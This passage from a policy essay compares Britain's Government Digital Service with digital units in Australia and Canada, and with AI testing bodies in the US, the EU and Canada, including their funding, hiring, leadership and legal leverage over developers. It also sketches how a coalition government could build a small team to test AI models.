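In October 2016 Angus Taylor, the assistant minister for digital transformation, renamed the office the Digital Transformation Agency and gave it responsibility for all technology policy, including procurement. He put O'Loughlin, a career official, above Shetler, who resigned the next month. Shetler later said that Taylor wanted a policy agency that would stop building things, according to iTnews' *Shetler quit after 'disagreement' with Assistant Minister*, though Taylor had told staff he wanted to combine policy, strategy and implementation. Shetler's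 account fits the staffing figures better. The government dropped the single website, GOV.AU, and its team shrank from 53 people to 12, according to iTnews' *Australia will no longer get a single government website*. Taylor's office said it would instead reduce the number of government websites, then about 1,500, and improve their quality.

An Australian Senate committee examined the government's digital services in 2018. Its majority found the Digital Transformation Agency's contribution "muted", because the agency helped with separate projects instead of supporting digital work across government, according to Government News' *DTA ‘not at centre’ of government’s digital thinking*. Government senators disagreed, arguing in the Parliament of Australia's *Government senators' dissenting report* that departments were legally accountable for their services and that the agency was right to be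 "collaborative and persuasive".

The committee had split along political lines, as The Mandarin's *Sidelined and toothless, is the DTA no longer the disruptor some want* pointed out, so neither side was impartial. But both sides described an agency that advised departments and could not run their projects for them, and they disagreed mainly about whether this was a problem. The dissenters also had a reasonable constitutional point, since Parliament will still blame the benefits minister if a central unit designs a benefits website and it fails.

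Some of what Australia borrowed survived as rules, such as a contract limit, which a government can keep without a famous digital unit to defend it. The government senators cited a policy that limited large IT contracts to A$100 million or an initial term of three years, much like the British ban on contracts above £100 million. They also reported that the marketplace had handled more than A$151 million of business, over 70 per cent of it for small and medium-sized firms.

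The agency itself kept changing. In 2021 the government drastically restructured the agency's work on building services, and two of its most senior executives left soon afterwards, according to iTnews' *DTA loses half its leadership team to Defence, Services Australia*. One had worked under four chief executives in about five years. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025) is addressed to the finance minister, so the agency has also moved out of the prime minister's department. Departments may have expected such changes from the beginning, because governments had already replaced or absorbed two earlier central bodies for digital policy, which James and Chowns listed when writing for the Australian Parliament while the office was new.

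### The Canadian Digital Service

Canada copied GDS on a much smaller scale. Its 2017 budget created the Canadian Digital Service and named GDS, USDS and 18F as the models. Mergel's *Digital service teams in government* puts the service's funding at C$25 million for the first three years and its staff in 2017 at 24. GDS had 653 staff at about that time, according to Amanda Clarke's *Digital government units* (2019).

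The service began in the Treasury Board Secretariat, the central department that oversees federal spending and administration, but it had no power over other departments' spending. One of its founders told Mergel that it was "more of a voluntary mechanism" than GDS and didn't "have the same sticks". It could work only with departments that wanted its help. The tax agency, for example, asked it to study how people on low incomes filed their returns.

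Clarke offers a good explanation for the missing powers. When GDS was set up, hardly anybody at the centre of British government was managing technology, so GDS could take control without displacing a rival. Canada had been an early leader in online government and already had chief information officers and central service programmes, which shared the powers that GDS held alone. To copy GDS fully, Canada would have had to take powers from people who were using them, some of them in the same secretariat.

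GDS's software was easier to copy than its authority. The Canadian service used GDS's published code to build its own version of Notify, a tool that lets departments send emails and text messages to the public. Departments adopted it because it saved them work. The Canadian service's first permanent chief executive, Aaron Snow, also came from abroad. He had co-founded 18F in Washington.

In July 2023 the government moved the service to Employment and Social Development Canada, the department responsible for pensions and unemployment insurance. The transfer took only the prime minister's recommendation and a one-sentence order, published in the Canada Gazette as *Order Transferring from the Treasury Board Secretariat to the Department of Employment* (2023). The move brought the service closer to programmes that millions of Canadians use, which may suit a team of designers. But it also took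 the service out of the centre of government, and Clarke treats a place there as part of the definition of a digital unit.

### The studies by Clarke and Mergel

Clarke compared six digital units: GDS, USDS, 18F, the Australian agency, the Canadian service and one in Ontario. She searched for public documents from 2011 to 2017 and interviewed five GDS officials of different ranks. She found that the units had almost the same beliefs. They all wanted to test early versions on users, break up large contracts, build tools that several departments could share, and put working services ahead of long plans. But they differed in their powers and resources, with annual budgets ranging from US$12 million in Ontario to US$140 million at GDS.

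Clarke classed GDS and the Australian agency as "top-down" units, which set rules for departments, and the Canadian and American units as "diffuse" ones, which offered departments help. Burton's account and the Senate inquiry suggest that the Australian agency, though it set a standard for departments' services, had much less authority in practice than this grouping implies. Clarke did interviews only in Britain, so she had less chance to notice the difference.

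Digital units with more power did not clearly get better results. Departments resented GDS's controls and the attitude of some of its staff, and Clarke suggests that a unit with fewer powers might achieve more in the long run because it provokes less resistance. She also says governments were copying digital units on a "shallow evidence base". The units had usually started with easier projects, and their methods might have worked as well without a new unit. She cites New Zealand, where a committee of nine deputy chief executives coordinated digital services without a central team of engineers.

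Mergel did much more interviewing, speaking between 2016 and 2018 to 75 people connected with eight teams in seven countries (Estonia, Denmark, Britain, the United States, Italy, Finland and Canada). She started with the two American teams, asked the founders where they had looked for ideas, and then approached the teams they named. This was a good way to trace how the form spread but was less suited to finding failures, because founders are unlikely to name a unit that nobody admired.

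She found that governments copied freely but changed what they copied. All but one of the teams had leaders from private companies. Italy's commissioner, Diego Piacentini, came from Amazon and said there was no perfect model, so his team took the parts that seemed to work. The hard part, he said, was adapting them, which often meant changing Italian law. The former head of Denmark's digital agency said his country had taken from Britain the idea of making online services the default, although he thought the British had never managed it.

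Mergel states that her interviews do not show how well the teams performed, since they record what the teams said about their own work. The two studies also disagree about Estonia, probably the most admired country in this field. Mergel counts its chief information office as a digital service team, while Clarke cites Estonia as having succeeded without a digital unit. A government could therefore cite Estonia to argue for or against creating a new unit.

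Some digital leaders have since become more cautious about central control. At a meeting of officials from 16 countries, reported in Global Government Forum's *Digital units*, one national digital leader said that central units had perhaps taken too much control, and another said his work was about giving agencies useful things.

### AI testing bodies in Washington, Brussels and Ottawa

An AI testing body needs less from other departments than a digital unit does. It can do its main work without changing how the tax office builds a website, so it should avoid most of the resistance that Shetler met in Canberra. But it needs scarce researchers and the cooperation of a few companies.

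The Biden administration announced a US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, in the same weeks that Britain's Institute began, and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Paul Christiano, who had been on the Taskforce's advisory board, became the US institute's head of AI safety. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

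FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before. That would pay 52 people $192,000 each, the top of the ordinary federal scale in 2024, and leave nothing for computing, benefits or other expenses. A bill to establish the centre in law would give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, thought it needed about $100 million, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed that it could use more.

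The centre has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 Collin Burns lost the job within days of starting. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, The Washington Post reported that the White House had realised he used to work for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, a former energy official, left after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*) and still held both jobs in November.

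Britain managed Ian Hogarth's ties to AI companies by making him sell shares and stay out of certain decisions. If the Post's account is right, Washington treated a past job at one company as a reason to remove somebody. A government may have good reason to worry about a director's loyalties, but a rule like Washington's would exclude many of the best candidates, because most people who understand the newest models have worked for one of a handful of developers.

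The centre does examine unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. But it has stopped publishing its research, and ABC News reports that Congress began asking why in August 2026. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre to report to it informally. This could bring the centre more money and attention, but critics fear that the White House will suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Britain's Institute also reports to the heart of government, so the same objection applies to it, though it has continued to publish.

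In October 2026 Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force, which reports directly to him and his chief of staff. According to the Hindustan Times article *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, its job is to coordinate the government's work on AI, much like Britain's 2026 AI Taskforce. Trump has therefore backed a coordinating group, while the people who test models remain in a small office with a part-time head.

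The European Commission created its AI Office in January 2024 by its own decision, before the AI Act had become law, and initially set aside about €46 million for it. The Office belongs to the Commission's technology department and had more than 125 staff in 2025. It oversees the Act and develops AI policy, so only some of its staff evaluate models. Its first head, Lucilla Sioli, was a career Commission official.

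The Office's legal powers are much stronger than those of the British or American bodies. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model for refusing access for an evaluation, for example, by up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Office has to recruit under rules that cover the whole EU civil service. Many of its specialists are contract agents, who have fixed-term contracts on a common pay scale. They must normally be EU citizens, so the Office may be unable to hire a talented British or Indian engineer living in Paris.

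Canada announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of what the British Institute gets. It belongs to the industry department, but much of its research goes through CIFAR, an independent research organisation that was due to receive C$27 million of the money. University researchers can take part without becoming civil servants, so Canada has largely avoided the pay problem. But a professor with a grant is less likely to set aside other work when a company offers a model for testing ten days before its release.

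| | Britain | United States | European Union | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Prime Minister | Commerce secretary, with informal reporting to the White House | European Commission | Minister responsible for AI |
| Money | £60 million a year, plus £120 million promised | $10 million a year | About €46 million at the start | C$50 million over five years |
| Leadership | Chair from outside government, full-time director | Acting director who also runs NIST | Career official as first head | Officials, with academics leading research |
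| Hiring and pay | Exceptions agreed in advance, pay up to £145,000 | Faster hiring for AI jobs, federal pay limits | Fixed-term contracts on EU scales | Partly through outside research bodies |
| Leverage over developers | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Legal power to demand access and impose fines | No legal power to demand access |

The United States, the EU and Canada each lack something that the Institute had by the end of 2024. The United States has AI companies and access to their models, but it has given its testers little money. The EU has an AI law, and Canada has AI researchers.

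### Which British conditions have substitutes

Many leaders, like the British prime minister, can create a unit without legislation. Abbott announced the Australian office in a press release, and the Canadian order of 2023 was one sentence long. Obama created USDS and the European Commission created the AI Office without new laws. Where the law fixes the structure of ministries, a government can usually put the team inside an existing agency. Japan did this in February 2024, when it placed its AI safety institute in a public agency for information technology and chose Akiko Murakami, an insurance executive, to run the institute.

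A prime minister who can also expect other ministers to cooperate is harder to find elsewhere. Sunak led a single-party government and could dismiss any minister who obstructed him. Their cooperation matters less for testing models than for rebuilding public services, but even a testing body may need the intelligence agencies to lend it experts.

Britain's second advantage was the Civil Service Commission, a single regulator that could agree class approvals with the Institute. The American equivalent is the Office of Personnel Management, which in December 2023 allowed agencies to hire for certain AI jobs without the usual ranking of candidates. Its director, Scott Kupor, is one of the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force and could make hiring easier. The remaining obstacle is money. Kratsios told Congress that the centre needed resources to bring in talented people for "tours of duty".

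Canada's Public Service Commission can exclude particular jobs from the normal hiring law, but only with the cabinet's formal approval. In the EU, the European Parliament and the member states set the staff rules in legislation, so no regulator can waive them. The European Commission can appoint special advisers and negotiate their pay individually, which is useful for hiring one eminent scientist but would be an odd way to employ a whole team. It can also pay outside firms and universities to run tests, but this has the same drawback that the Taskforce faced in 2023.

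London has an unusual number of AI researchers, largely because Google DeepMind has its headquarters there. Montreal, Toronto, Paris and Zurich are decent substitutes. Washington and Brussels are weaker, but a government whose capital has no local AI industry can open the office in another city. Even the Institute, with London as its base, announced an office in San Francisco in 2024. The drawback, as Shetler's Sydney office suggests, is that a team far from the capital may find it harder to win over the officials there. This probably matters less for a testing body than for a digital unit.

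The early agreements with developers are the hardest advantage to reproduce. In 2023 the companies were keen to show governments that they were responsible, and Britain was almost alone in offering to test their models. A government that asks now is one of many, and Washington has already pressed companies to let American officials test first. It would also have no record of keeping secrets or finding anything useful.

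A law can replace part of this goodwill if the country's market is large enough. The EU's 450 million people give a company a strong reason to obey, but a developer might not sell its newest model in a country of five million. Smaller countries could test models together, share the results and specialise, for example in how models behave in their own languages. They can also start with models whose weights anyone can download, which they can test without permission. By late 2026 the best of these were only some months behind the leading closed models, so a new team could do useful work while it sought access to the closed ones.

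### A coalition government with fixed pay scales

Suppose a country has three parties in its cabinet and pays no technical specialist more than €80,000. It wants to set up a team of 30 people to test AI models. Its prime minister cannot order the finance or interior minister to help, because each leads a party that could bring the government down.

A coalition can set up a startup inside government. Mergel points out that GDS began under one, when Conservatives and Liberal Democrats agreed on the need for better services and fewer IT disasters. Maude, a Conservative, ran his efficiency programme with Danny Alexander, the Liberal Democrat minister in charge of public spending. Finland also set up a small digital team, called D9, by agreement among its governing parties. Finland first commissioned a report, which drew on 48 interviews with government agencies, produced 1,024 suggestions and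 gave the parties something to agree on.

The imaginary government could copy this by naming two sponsors from different parties, such as the prime minister and the finance minister, and writing the team's budget and purpose into the coalition agreement. A small committee of ministers could settle disputes, as the Vaccine Taskforce's panel did. Setting up the team this way would take longer than Sunak needed in 2023, and either sponsor could block a decision. But the team would probably be safer after an election, because at least one of the parties that created it might well be in the next government.

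Before changing any law, the government could borrow academics, take secondees whose employers keep paying them, and hire outside testers by contract. If it has a research institute that sets its own salaries, it could place the team there. The Institute's Inspect software is free, so the team would not have to build its own testing platform. The team would need a clear conflict-of-interest policy before its first secondee arrived from an AI company.

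This might support ten people for a year or two. To employ 30 people at, say, €160,000 each, the government would have to pay each of them an allowance of €80,000 on top of the normal maximum. That would add €2.4 million a year, a trivial amount in a national budget. The obstacle is legal authority. If the pay scale is set by statute, parliament has to authorise the allowance. If it is set by an agreement with the unions, the government has to negotiate an exception with them, and they may reasonably ask why nurses or tax inspectors should not have one too.

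If the law required a full competition for every post, hiring would need a second change. Parliament could allow a fixed number of temporary appointments and have an independent body approve the method, as Britain does with class approvals. Italy chose a faster and riskier solution. Piacentini told Mergel that his post as commissioner gave him special powers to hire people outside the normal process, and he soon had a team of 20. But the post was temporary, and when it ended in 2019, the government had to create a permanent department to continue the work.

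Two further changes would depend on the team's purpose. The team would need legal protection for companies' secrets if the country's freedom of information law might otherwise force it to release them. It would need the power to demand access to models only if ministers wanted to test them against a developer's wishes, and a small country might decide that this power was not worth a dispute with developers. Parliament would have to debate all of these changes in public, which would slow the project but also let opposition parties shape it and perhaps feel some responsibility for it.

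### Whether the authority travels with the name

One view is that governments can copy the form if they adapt its parts. Mergel's interviews give this view some support, since the Canadian and Italian teams knew they could not reproduce GDS and changed the design to suit local conditions. Canada's voluntary service has kept going and produced tools that departments chose to use. Canada's AI institute likewise relies on the country's universities because Ottawa could not easily build a British-style team of highly paid civil servants.

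The opposite view is that governments copy the name and the casual clothes without the authority. Shetler came to believe this about Australia, where he said there was no political will for real change. He had just lost his job and was not neutral, but the collapse of GOV.AU supports his view. The American testing centre fits it too. In three years the centre has had three names and a flat budget, and its last two permanent directors served a combined total of less than four months.

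The second view is more convincing for digital units than for AI testers. A digital unit needs more than persuasion to make departments give up their websites, and Australia adopted GDS's task without GDS's power to stop spending. A testing team does not need that power. The American testers found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent without it and with very little money. Their later difficulties came from decisions about staffing and publication that the administration could reverse without redesigning the team.

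Even testers can adapt the form only so far, though. A government can use a research institute instead of a civil service team, or a law instead of a voluntary agreement, but it is much harder to do without several years of funding and a leader who stays long enough to use it. Australia is now trying this second kind of copy. In November 2025 its government announced an AI safety institute inside the industry department, with A$29.9 million. The institute will have to persuade foreign companies to show it their models, which Australia has little power to demand, but it will not have to take websites away from other departments.
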